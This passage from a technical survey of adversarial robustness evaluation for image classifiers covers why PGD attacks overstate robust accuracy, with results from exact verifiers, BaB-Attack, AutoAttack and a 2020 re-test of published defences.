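|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 20 | 25% |
| 0.01 | 50 | 50% |

With a step of 0.2, half of the starts above 0 jump over the adversarial interval. With a step of 0.01, 20 steps cover only 0.2, so starts below 0.25 or above 0.75 never reach the interval. No step size can succeed from more than 50% of starts, because those below 0 don't move.

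Branch and bound would return $x = 0.5$ without splitting, as it did when the constant was 0.4. Its relaxation covers the whole ball, while a gradient gives only the slope at one point.

### Step size and cycles

Runs on real networks also get stuck in cycles. If the step size is fixed and each update depends only on the current point, a run that returns to an earlier point will repeat the same steps forever. Doldo and colleagues used this to stop runs early. On four of their five ImageNet networks, at least half of the surviving images had entered a cycle within 90 steps, so most of a 1,000-step run on those images would have repeated earlier points. Cycles were much rarer on two of the four CIFAR-100 networks, where most of the surviving images had not entered one after 1,000 steps.

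Doldo and colleagues observed cycles only on the boundary of the ball, whereas the one between 0.4 and 0.6 is in the interior. They suggest that a typical run heads for a high-loss point outside the ball and the projection keeps pushing it back. Robust images can produce such cycles, but a cycle doesn't prove robustness, only that this run, with this start and step size, will never succeed.

A smaller step can end a cycle like the one in the small network, but no single step size is best for every network. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, compared steps of $\varepsilon/10$, $\varepsilon/4$ and $2\varepsilon$ on 43 defended networks. A step of $\varepsilon/4$ was best on average, but on a few networks the best step was $2\varepsilon$, which can carry a pixel from one side of the ball to the other.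 Croce and Hein suspect that the gradients of those networks are misleading for ordinary PGD, and that such large steps turn PGD into a kind of informed random search. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) recommends trying a full grid of PGD settings with many restarts, because the default settings can give a misleading score.

The number of steps also matters, and PGD has no built-in test of when to stop. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang et al., 2023) ran a version of PGD with an automatic step size on 88 CIFAR-10 images and 85 from a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The step at which it found its highest loss varied widely between images and often came after the default limit. The paper proposes a different optimiser that checks whether the loss could still rise locally. This check can detect a run that stopped too early, but not whether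 a better point exists elsewhere. In the small network, a run stuck at $x = -0.5$ would pass the check because the loss is flat there.

### Restarts and basins of attraction

The set of starting points from which a run ends in success is the basin of attraction of the adversarial examples. Suppose it takes up a share $p$ of the ball. A single random start then fails with probability $1 - p$, and $n$ independent starts all fail with probability

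$$(1 - p)^n$$

For the small network with a step of 0.2, $p$ is 0.25, and ten restarts all fail 5.6% of the time. If $p$ is 0.001, 500 restarts all fail about 61% of the time, and reducing that to 5% takes about 3,000 restarts.

A basin can occupy a very small fraction of an image's perturbation ball because the ball has so many dimensions. For example, a box-shaped basin that covers 99% of the permitted range of each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values occupies only $0.99^{3072}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-14}$, of the ball. Real basins have other shapes and are often much larger, as the three-step successes show, but nobody can tell their size from a failed run.

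More steps and more restarts both lowered the score of the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, tested at $\varepsilon = 0.3$.

| Attack | Steps | Starts | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

The score can stop falling as restarts are added even when PGD has missed many adversarial examples, because $p$, the chance that one restart succeeds, differs between images. Suppose 100 images have $p = 0.5$ and another 100 have $p = 0.0001$. Ten restarts break nearly all of the first group. Going from 10 to 100 restarts then breaks only about one more image, so the score barely changes, although about 99 images with adversarial examples remain unbroken.

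Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) tested four CIFAR-10 networks in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*. Extra restarts of ordinary PGD had almost no effect, but PGD with a different loss found adversarial examples for more images with the same amount of computation. Even with a single restart for each wrong class, it did better than ordinary PGD with hundreds of restarts.

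### The choice of loss

PGD can't maximise the number of errors directly, because that number is constant almost everywhere and has no useful gradient. It needs a substitute that varies smoothly. Cross-entropy, the usual choice, is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network assigns to the true class. Its gradient is

$$-(1 - p_y)\,\nabla f_y + \sum_{j \neq y} p_j \,\nabla f_j$$

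When the network is very confident, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_j$ is close to 0, so the gradient is tiny. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so a tiny gradient is a problem only if it rounds to zero. If the true class's logit is at least 110 above every other logit, the other probabilities are below about $10^{-47}$. The common 32-bit format rounds numbers that small to zero, so the computed gradient is exactly zero. PGD then stays where it started, as it does on the flat part of the small network.

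Multiplying all the logits by 100 can cause this failure by turning a margin of 1.1 into 110. The predictions don't change, so the adversarial examples and robust accuracy stay the same. This is a simple case of gradient masking, in which a network still has adversarial examples but its gradients become useless for finding them.

Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Most entries of the network's cross-entropy gradient were exactly zero. Dividing the logits by a constant restored the gradients and made PGD far more effective. Changing the loss had a similar effect. Under their automatic version of PGD, the network's accuracy was 79.67% with the cross-entropy loss and 44.50% with a rescaled margin loss and five restarts.

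The plain margin loss is $-m(x)$, the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit. It is positive exactly when the attack has succeeded, and it doesn't flatten out when the network is confident. The rescaled version divides it by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change it. On the 43 defended networks, PGD with momentum and a step of $\varepsilon/4$ left an average accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the margin loss and 50.47% with the rescaled loss. On individual networks, however, the plain margin loss left accuracy up to 21 points higher than the rescaled loss did, and never more than 5 points lower.

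These averages include several defences whose robustness PGD with cross-entropy badly overestimated. The differences between losses can be much smaller elsewhere, and neither cross-entropy nor the margin loss always gives the stronger attack. The table shows results from Liang and colleagues for their automatic version of PGD, using $\ell_\infty$ balls. The last column counts an image as surviving only if the attack failed on it with both losses.

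| Network | ε | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 69.44% | 67.71% | 67.33% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 0.016 | 46.78% | 47.54% | 45.20% |

On the ImageNet subset, each loss produced adversarial examples for some images that the other missed, and using both lowered the score by about 1.6 points compared with using the better one alone.

The margin loss can also miss adversarial examples, because it follows whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit. Suppose an image has a single value $x$ between −1 and 1 and there are two wrong classes, A and B. Class A's logit minus the true class's is $0.9x - 1$, and class B's is $-1.1x - 1$. A is ahead of B for positive $x$, but its difference reaches only −0.1 at $x = 1$, so it never overtakes the true class. B is ahead of A for negative $x$, and its difference reaches 0.1 at $x = -1$, which is an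 adversarial example. A run succeeds only if it starts at a negative $x$, because from a positive $x$ it follows A and moves toward $x = 1$. Two random restarts succeed with probability $1 - 0.5^2$, or 75%. One run targeting A and one targeting B always succeed, because the run targeting B moves toward $x = -1$ from any start.

Gowal and colleagues introduced this type of example to motivate their attack, MultiTargeted, which aims at one wrong class per run. They prove that if a network with $C$ classes is linear throughout the ball, $C - 1$ such runs are enough to find the worst point. In a simulation with a million random three-class linear classifiers, ordinary PGD with two restarts found an adversarial example in 96.16% of the cases where one existed.

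Networks with ReLUs are not linear, so the guarantee doesn't hold exactly for them. Gowal and colleagues found that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks were close to linear within the ball and that MultiTargeted was the stronger attack on them. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues was much less linear. With equal computation, ordinary PGD with 1,800 restarts did slightly better on it, reducing accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted. A run has more places to get stuck in such a network, so using the computation for restarts with a single loss worked better.

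### The argument from similar loss values

Although PGD can fail in many ways, researchers came to trust it. Their main argument goes back to an experiment by Mądry and colleagues, who tested networks with and without adversarial training. For several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each image until the loss levelled off. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the ball, but for each image and network the final losses were close together, with no outliers.

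They concluded that the loss has many local maxima of nearly equal height, so it hardly matters which one a run reaches. They therefore conjectured that no other first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input, would find much higher maxima than PGD. If so, a network that resists PGD would resist all such attacks. They acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher losses might exist, but argued that first-order methods would rarely find them.

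The experiment is good evidence about what random restarts usually reach. If 100,000 independent runs all fail, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.003% of random starts lead to success. But an adversarial example can be reachable from an even smaller fraction of starts, so similar final losses don't show that none exists. The agreement is also misleading in the small network, where every run that starts below 0 ends with exactly the same loss.

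Even if every run came close to the highest loss, PGD could still miss an adversarial example. Attack accuracy depends on whether the margin is positive or negative, and the best point found could have a margin of 0.02 when the true minimum is −0.01. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST results show that restarts can matter even when different runs reach similar losses. Going from one start to 20 lowered attack accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 points.

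Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals*, tested the conjecture. Their attack places a small box around the current point and computes linear bounds on the network's output over the box, using a relaxation similar to verifiers' relaxations. It moves along the slope of these bounds for several steps, then runs ordinary PGD from there. They repeated the experiment of Mądry and colleagues on two images. Ordinary PGD failed from all 100,000 random starts, and its final losses were close together, between 0 and 1. The new attack found adversarial examples from more than 50,000 of 100,000 starts, many with much higher losses.

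Wang and colleagues chose the two images from those where PGD failed and their attack succeeded, so the result doesn't show how common such images are. It is also debatable whether the result refutes the conjecture as stated, because bounds over a box contain more information than the gradient at a point. But the last stage of their attack was ordinary PGD, so PGD could reach those adversarial examples from a better start. For these two images at least, 100,000 similar losses did not show that PGD had come close to the worst point.

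Stronger attacks have only slightly lowered PGD's early scores for the two networks that Mądry and colleagues published as a challenge, even though PGD can miss adversarial examples for individual images. The MNIST network had a listed accuracy of 89.62% under PGD with 50 restarts of 100 steps, and the CIFAR-10 network had 45.21% under 10 restarts of 20 steps. Gowal and colleagues lowered these figures to 88.18% and 44.03% by combining several much longer attacks. Their ordinary PGD with 1,800 restarts lowered the MNIST figure to 88.21%, slightly below the 88.42% from the attack of Wang and colleagues. The later scores are still upper bounds on robust accuracy, so the comparison can't show how close either the early or the later scores are to it.

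Loss curves cannot replace a count of successful attacks. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) reports 20-step PGD runs on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images in the same format as MNIST. The average loss rose in much the same way on adversarially trained networks whose accuracy under attack differed substantially. A curve that levels off after a few steps shows that the run has stopped raising the loss, which can happen at the point of highest loss in the ball, in a cycle or on a flat region.

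## Overstatement measured on networks small enough to verify

When an exact verifier resolves every test image, an attack's overstatement is the robust accuracy it estimates minus the exact robust accuracy. On the small ReLU networks where researchers have made this comparison, ordinary PGD overstated robust accuracy by 0.1 to more than 10 percentage points. Much longer attacks overstated it far less, and on one CIFAR-10 network they matched the exact value. On most adversarially trained networks, however, the verifier does not resolve some of the images that survive even the longest attacks, so the overstatement can only be given as a range.

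### PGD against exact verification

Tjeng and colleagues ran both PGD and their exact verifier on the same networks. Four of these use the small convolutional MNIST architecture with 4,804 ReLUs. Each had certified training for the $\varepsilon$ at which it was tested, and the verifier resolved all 10,000 test images for each. The last column below gives the share of images on which PGD failed, counting only those that the network classifies correctly before perturbation and that have an adversarial example.

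| ε | Clean accuracy | After PGD | Robust accuracy | Overstatement | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 0.27 points | 11% |
| 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 1.14 points | 18% |
| 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 3.09 points | 21% |
| 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 9.76 points | 43% |

PGD missed adversarial examples for 27 images at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and for 976 at $\varepsilon = 0.4$. The networks tested at larger $\varepsilon$ have more images with adversarial examples, which explains part of the increase, but PGD also missed a growing share of those images. Tjeng and colleagues don't state how many steps PGD took. Their analysis of the misses uses a single random start per image, so the attack was probably weak by current standards.

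They tested seven other combinations of network and $\varepsilon$. For six of these combinations, the verifier ran out of time on some images, so the overstatement is known only as a range.

| Network | Training | ε | After PGD | Robust accuracy | Overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, large convolutional | certified | 0.1 | 97.38% | 97.26% to 97.27% | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | certified | 0.3 | 80.30% | 75.81% to 75.88% | 4.42 to 4.49 |
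| MNIST, small convolutional | adversarial | 0.1 | 95.90% | 92.79% to 95.79% | 0.11 to 3.11 |
| MNIST, two hidden layers | adversarial | 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% | 0.71 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | certified | 0.1 | 88.49% | 69.19% to 85.64% | 2.85 to 19.30 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | certified | 2/255 | 51.77% | 49.80% to 50.16% | 1.61 to 1.97 |
| CIFAR-10, residual | certified | 8/255 | 23.48% | 22.40% to 22.71% | 0.77 to 1.08 |

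The lower end of each range is proven overstatement, because the verifier found an adversarial example for every image counted there. The upper end also counts every unresolved image, as if each had an adversarial example. For the network with one hidden layer, the upper end is too high because an earlier semidefinite verifier had already proved 372 of the unresolved images robust. Excluding them lowers the maximum from 19.30 to 15.58 points.

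The residual network's figure looks small partly because the network classifies only 27% of the unaltered images correctly, so an attack can fail on only a few. PGD failed on 18% to 23% of the correctly classified images that had an adversarial example, about the same share as on the small MNIST network at $\varepsilon = 0.3$.

### Misses near the edge of the ball

Tjeng and colleagues also examined which adversarial examples PGD missed. For the four small MNIST networks, they grouped the images by the distance $r(x)$ to the nearest adversarial example, in steps of 0.01, and computed PGD's success rate in each group. PGD nearly always succeeded when the nearest example was close to the original image, but its success rate fell sharply as $r(x)$ approached $\varepsilon$.

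They had expected this, because when an adversarial example is nearby, adversarial examples usually fill more of the ball and can be reached from more starting points. The one-input network from the previous section behaves the same way. With a constant of 0.45, its nearest adversarial example is at 0.45, and a step size of 0.2 succeeds from 25% of starts. With a constant of 0.3, the adversarial interval widens to span 0.3 to 0.7, and the same step size succeeds from 50% of starts.

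Most of the missed images on these networks are therefore robust in a slightly smaller ball, so the error is less serious than it appears from the percentages. But Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this pattern by training a network to have as many adversarial examples as possible at distances just under $\varepsilon$, so that it looks robust under PGD when it isn't.

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured an attack's error as a distance. Their MNIST network had fewer than 100 hidden units and 97% accuracy. For each of ten images, they searched for a close adversarial example for each of the nine wrong labels. The attack, by Carlini and Wagner, uses gradients to minimise the sum of the distance from the original image and a penalty that applies until the network gives the chosen label. They then used Reluplex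 in a binary search to find the true minimum distance to within 0.001.

For the $\ell_\infty$ distance, 38 of the 90 searches finished on the ordinary network and 81 on an adversarially trained version. On both networks, the nearest adversarial example was on average about 12% closer than the one the attack had found, and in many cases it was 30% to 40% closer. The attack had got stuck in local minima, and in the worst cases gradient descent had started by moving away from the nearest example. When Carlini and colleagues first took a small step towards the nearest example, the attack converged to it. Small random steps did not help much.

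The attack estimated the benefit of adversarial training more accurately than the distances themselves. On the 35 searches that finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the true mean distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The mean distance found by the attack rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. The attack overstated both means by similar proportions, so the errors nearly cancelled in the ratio.

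Carlini and colleagues took the average error of 12% as support for Mądry and colleagues' conjecture that gradient-based attacks come close to the best possible. Such an error inflates a robustness score more when more images have an $r(x)$ just below $\varepsilon$. For example, if an image's nearest adversarial example is at distance 0.09 and the attack finds only one that is 12% farther away, at about 0.101, the image counts as robust at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. If a network has few such images, its score is still almost correct.

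### Networks trained on PGD's own examples

All four networks in the first table were trained with certified training, whereas the leading networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were trained adversarially. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, made adversarially trained networks verifiable by adding two penalties to the training loss. One penalty keeps weights small, so that many can be set to zero, and the other discourages unstable ReLUs.

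*Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) lists the results for these networks alongside PGD scores and the share of images on which the verifier timed out. The table shows the small convolutional networks, with a limit of 120 seconds per image.

| Dataset | ε | Clean accuracy | After PGD | Robust accuracy | Overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
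| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.68% | 95.13% | 94.33% to 94.38% | 0.75 to 0.80 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 97.33% | 92.05% | 80.68% to 81.70% | 10.35 to 11.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 61.12% | 49.92% | 45.93% to 47.79% | 2.13 to 3.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 40.45% | 26.78% | 20.27% to 22.74% | 4.04 to 6.51 |

In every row, the proven overstatement is larger than for Tjeng and colleagues' certified convolutional or residual networks at the same $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$ on MNIST, it is more than three times as large as for the small certified network. This may be because adversarial training removes the adversarial examples that PGD finds, so those that remain tend to be ones it misses. But the two groups of networks also differ in accuracy, and the two papers may have run PGD with different settings, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

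### Binarized networks

The largest errors come from binarized networks, in which each weight is −1, 0 or 1 and each hidden unit outputs 0 or 1. Verifying such a network is a problem in Boolean logic, and Jia and Rinard built a solver for the constraints these units produce. On convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, it was hundreds to thousands of times faster than exact verification of real-valued networks with the same architecture, and it timed out on at most 0.01% of the images.

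Each network was trained adversarially for one value of $\varepsilon$ and tested at several, running PGD for 100 steps. These results are for the larger architecture.

| Dataset | Training ε | Test ε | After PGD | Robust accuracy | Overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.1 | 95.47% | 91.68% | 3.79 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.1 | 94.82% | 93.71% | 1.11 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.3 | 86.98% | 40.14% | 46.84 |
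| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.3 | 87.90% | 77.59% | 10.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 2/255 | 38.22% | 30.49% | 7.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 2/255 | 32.45% | 31.20% | 1.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 8/255 | 19.60% | 4.98% | 14.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 8/255 | 26.41% | 22.55% | 3.86 |

PGD is unreliable here even for comparing networks. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$ on MNIST, the two networks' PGD scores differ by less than one point, but their robust accuracies differ by 37 points. At the smaller $\varepsilon$ on each dataset, the less robust network has the higher PGD score.

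PGD overstates the robustness of these networks mainly because of the gradient it follows. A binarized unit jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold and is flat everywhere else, so its true derivative can't guide the attack. PGD uses the derivative of a smooth curve instead, and the choice of curve strongly affects the size of the overstatement. Jia and Rinard trained the larger CIFAR-10 network for $\varepsilon = 8/255$ with a fixed curve and then with one whose steepness they readjusted in every epoch to make PGD as effective as possible. The PGD scores were almost the same, at 24.98% and 24.69%, but robust accuracy rose from 14.70% to 20.08%.

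The 47-point gap on a binarized network shows how wrong a PGD score can be when the gradients are poor, even after 100 steps. ReLU networks have usable gradients almost everywhere, so this result doesn't imply a similar gap for them.

### Attacks with 500 restarts

Zhang and colleagues ran much longer attacks than those described so far, on all 10,000 test images for each of eight small networks. They used two versions of PGD that target each wrong class in turn, each with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts, along with AutoAttack. They then ran the alpha-beta-CROWN verifier on every image on which all the attacks failed.

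In the table, networks A to E had adversarial training, and one of C, D and E combined it with certified training. F had ordinary training. G and H are the two CIFAR-10 networks of Tjeng and colleagues, which had certified training.

| Network | ε | Clean accuracy | Proved robust | After the attacks | Unresolved images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, MNIST | 0.3 | 97.94% | 81.71% | 82.18% | 47 |
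| B, MNIST | 0.3 | 96.33% | 67.46% | 73.62% | 616 |
| C, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 65.63% | 47.48% | 48.99% | 151 |
| D, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 68.73% | 49.65% | 52.30% | 265 |
| E, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 74.18% | 44.35% | 53.49% | 914 |
| F, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 63.14% | 9.00% | 21.07% | 1,207 |
| G, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 60.86% | 50.15% | 50.15% | 0 |
| H, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 27.07% | 22.43% | 22.44% | 1 |

The verifier proved network G robust on every image that survived the combined attacks, so the attacks' overstatement was exactly zero. The PGD run by Tjeng and colleagues had overstated the same network's robust accuracy by 1.62 points. For H, the overstatement fell from just over one point to at most 0.01 points. The earlier error on these two networks came from too little searching, and more computation removed all or nearly all of it.

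Networks C, D, E and G have the same architecture, with 6,244 ReLUs, but the number of unresolved images ranges from none for G to 914 for E. The bracket's width therefore depends heavily on how the networks were trained.

### Searching over activation patterns

Zhang and colleagues built an attack called BaB-Attack to find out whether the unresolved images had adversarial examples. It searches through the on/off patterns of the ReLUs, as branch and bound does. Unlike PGD, a search over patterns doesn't depend on a starting point. In the one-input network with a constant of 0.45, such a search minimises the margin separately for each pattern, and for "first ReLU on, second off" the minimum is −0.05, at $x = 0.5$.

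Verifiers usually split the subproblem with the worst bound first, which produces a wide, shallow search tree. An attack has to get deep into the tree quickly, because an adversarial example corresponds to one complete activation pattern. BaB-Attack searches from the top and bottom of the tree at the same time.

1. A version of PGD fills a pool with near misses, which are points in the ball with a small positive margin.
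2. The search from the top splits on eight ReLUs at a time. This turns each subproblem into 256 smaller ones, and a graphics processor computes a lower bound on the margin in each. The program discards every subproblem with a positive bound and picks the next ones to split at random, favouring those with the lowest bounds.
3. A mixed-integer solver then searches the most promising subproblems. To make its task smaller, the program also fixes any ReLU that is in the same state in all the near misses.
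4. The search from the bottom starts at a near miss and keeps most of its pattern. It frees the ReLUs on which the near misses disagree, and the solver finds the lowest margin that this allows. If the result is still not an adversarial example, it joins the pool.

Running PGD again from the near misses didn't help, because PGD had already produced them. The search from the bottom was the most productive part. On network B, the search from the top alone found adversarial examples for 6 images. Adding the search from the bottom raised this to 31, and also fixing the ReLUs on which the near misses agreed raised it to 32.

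| Network | Unresolved before | Broken by BaB-Attack | Proven overstatement (points) | Largest possible overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 47 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| B | 616 | 32 | 0.32 | 6.16 |
| C | 151 | 3 | 0.03 | 1.51 |
| D | 265 | 1 | 0.01 | 2.65 |
| E | 914 | 6 | 0.06 | 9.14 |
| F | 1,207 | 26 | 0.26 | 12.07 |

BaB-Attack broke 88 of the 3,200 unresolved images, with up to an hour for each. An ordinary mixed-integer solver with the same time limit broke 56. Six other attacks, including a setting of AutoAttack that uses more compute, together broke at most 11.

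The last two columns measure different things. For network E, the long attacks missed adversarial examples for at least six images, so they overstate its robustness by at least 0.06 percentage points. About 9% of the images are unresolved, including some that are robust but too hard for the verifier. The true overstatement therefore lies between 0.06 and about 9 points.

The small number of new adversarial examples is some evidence that most of the remaining images are robust, but BaB-Attack is a time-limited search and can also miss adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues plotted margins on four networks for the images that no attack broke, and BaB-Attack reached noticeably lower margins than the other attacks on all four. So PGD had not found the worst point in the perturbation balls around those images, even with 500 restarts of 1,000 steps.

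### What later verifiers did with unresolved images

Better verifiers have since resolved some images that earlier ones left open. Tjeng and colleagues left 36 images unresolved for network G and 31 for network H. If all their other answers still hold, subtracting their counts from the later totals of Zhang and colleagues implies how these images were resolved. For G, 35 were robust and one was not. For H, three were robust, 27 had an adversarial example and one stayed unresolved. Counting all unresolved images as robust would therefore have been nearly right for G but badly wrong for H.

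*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger set of results. It introduced BICCOS, one of the verifiers in the earlier comparison with Clip-and-Verify. When BICCOS proves that a subproblem is safe, it adds a constraint that it can use elsewhere in the search. For instance, if there is no adversarial example with ReLUs 1 and 3 both off, it adds the constraint that at least one of them is on. It also tries to prove the same subproblem with fewer ReLUs fixed, because a constraint on fewer ReLUs rules out more on/off patterns.

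Zhou and colleagues tested successive verifiers on seven small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, most of them adversarially trained, and compared the results with a fixed upper bound from attacks. All the percentages are multiples of 0.5, which fits a sample of 200 images per network, or 1,400 in total. On that basis, ERAN, an older verifier, left 213 images unresolved, Beta-CROWN left 110, and BICCOS left 42.

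At least 171 of the 213 images (80%) that ERAN left undecided are therefore robust. For the MNIST network, ERAN had proved 44.5% of the images robust, and the attack gave an upper bound of 76.5%. One version of BICCOS proved all 76.5% robust, so the attack score was exactly right on that sample. Half of the 42 images that BICCOS left undecided belong to one CIFAR-10 network, CNN-B, whose robust accuracy was still known only to lie between 54.5% and 65.0%.

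These results suggest that a wide bracket around a small adversarially trained network is mostly due to the verifier. They are weaker evidence about the images that are still unresolved, because verifiers tend to prove the easiest images first and the remainder may contain a larger share with adversarial examples. A sample of 200 is also too small to reveal an overstatement like the 0.06 points on network E, or about one image in 1,700.

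In a more recent case, the gap between the attack and verification bounds was narrow from the start. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, *Cascading Robustness Verification* reports that PGD broke 12% of the inputs on one small network and 10% on another, while the verifiers left at most 12% uncertified on either. At most about 2% of the inputs were therefore unresolved for each network.

### From small networks to large ones

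These figures do not necessarily apply to the large networks on a leaderboard. The first reason is that exact verification finishes only on unusual networks. Xiao and colleagues gave the verifier an hour per image on an MNIST network with plain adversarial training, and it proved only 19 of the first 100 images robust. After they penalised large weights during training and removed the smallest ones, it proved 89% of the test set robust with two minutes per image. Clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.17% to 98.99%.

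Changes that help a verifier may also help an attack. With fewer unstable ReLUs, the network has fewer linear pieces inside the ball, and PGD probably has fewer places to get stuck. If so, the overstatement would be smaller on verifiable networks than on others. However, the largest errors on ReLU networks occurred on MNIST at $\varepsilon$ of 0.3 and 0.4, where the balls are far larger than those used for photographs, so the MNIST figures could overestimate the error on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

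In Tjeng and colleagues' measurements, network size alone had no consistent effect on PGD's overstatement. Their large convolutional MNIST network has ten times as many ReLUs as their small one. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the overstatement was lower for the large network (about 0.1 points, compared with 0.27), but at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ it was higher (about 4.4 points, compared with 3.1). Two pairs of results are too few to extrapolate from, especially since even the large network is tiny compared with an ImageNet classifier.

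Attack scores on larger networks can't show the missing trend, because the attack's error may also change with size. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) criticises earlier studies for comparing networks of different sizes under PGD without checking whether the attack was failing for a known reason. It repeats the comparisons with a set of diagnostic checks and with AutoAttack. The checks and AutoAttack can expose a failing attack, but they don't give the true robust accuracy.

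The long attacks that worked well on networks G and H are also hard to repeat on large networks. With 500 restarts, the 29.1 million steps that Doldo and colleagues counted on ConvNeXt-L would become about 14.5 billion, more than the number of images in 11,000 passes through the ImageNet training set. Targeting each of the 999 wrong classes separately would multiply that again. Attacks on large networks therefore usually search each ball much less thoroughly than the attacks that reached zero overstatement on network G.

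## Standard attack suites and the re-testing of adversarially trained networks

Research groups testing large networks also used to choose their own attacks, step sizes and numbers of restarts, so published scores were hard to compare, and a weak attack made a defence look better. In 2020 Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a common minimum. It runs four attacks with the same settings on every network, and several scores in earlier sections come from it.

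### The four attacks in AutoAttack

The first two attacks use Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. APGD starts with a step of $2\varepsilon$, large enough to cross the whole ball, and each update also keeps part of the previous one, which is known as momentum. At fixed checkpoints it tests whether to halve the step. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

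- Fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then.

After halving the step size, the attack continues from the best point found so far. At $\varepsilon = 8/255$, halving at all eight checkpoints would reduce the step size from 16/255 to 0.0625/255.

In the one-input network used earlier, PGD with a step of 0.2 alternated forever between 0.4 and 0.6. Neither move raises the loss, so APGD's rule would halve the step to 0.1 at the next checkpoint. If we ignore momentum, the run would then reach the adversarial example at 0.5. Runs that start on the flat part below 0 would still fail.

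Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on the 43 defended networks. With cross-entropy, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. With the rescaled margin loss, it did so on 35 and reduced average accuracy to 48.53%, compared with 50.47% for the best single PGD setting. APGD did worse mainly on networks where PGD worked best with the extreme step size of $2\varepsilon$.

AutoAttack runs APGD once with cross-entropy. It then runs it with a targeted form of the rescaled margin loss, which aims at one wrong class $t$:

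$$-\frac{f_y - f_t}{f_{(1)} - \tfrac12\big(f_{(3)} + f_{(4)}\big)}$$

Here $f_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th highest logit. As in the untargeted form, multiplying all the logits by a positive constant doesn't change the loss. The attack runs nine times, once for each of the wrong classes with the nine highest scores on the original image. These are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10, but only nine of 999 on ImageNet.

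The third attack, FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), searches for the closest adversarial example rather than maximizing the loss. It treats the boundary between the true class and a target class as flat near the current point, moves towards the nearest point on it, and repeats. The image counts as broken if the adversarial example lies within $\varepsilon$ of the original. FAB also targets nine classes in turn. Its untargeted form needs the gradient of every logit at every step, which takes too much computation and memory with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

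The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so it can make progress on networks whose gradients are zero or misleading. It changes a randomly placed square of pixels and keeps the change only if the loss rises. AutoAttack runs it once, with up to 5,000 queries to the network.

The four attacks run in sequence, each on the images that survived the previous ones, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Every image that survives has been through 1,900 gradient-based steps (100 for each run of APGD and FAB) and the 5,000 queries. This search is short compared with the 500 restarts of 1,000 steps in the previous section, and even that longer search missed some adversarial examples.

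### The 2020 re-test

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers, covering MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Robust accuracy was lower than published for 48 of them. It fell by more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and by more than 30 for eight. For the remaining network, it was 0.03 points higher because the developers had already used a much longer attack, with 180 restarts of 200 steps.

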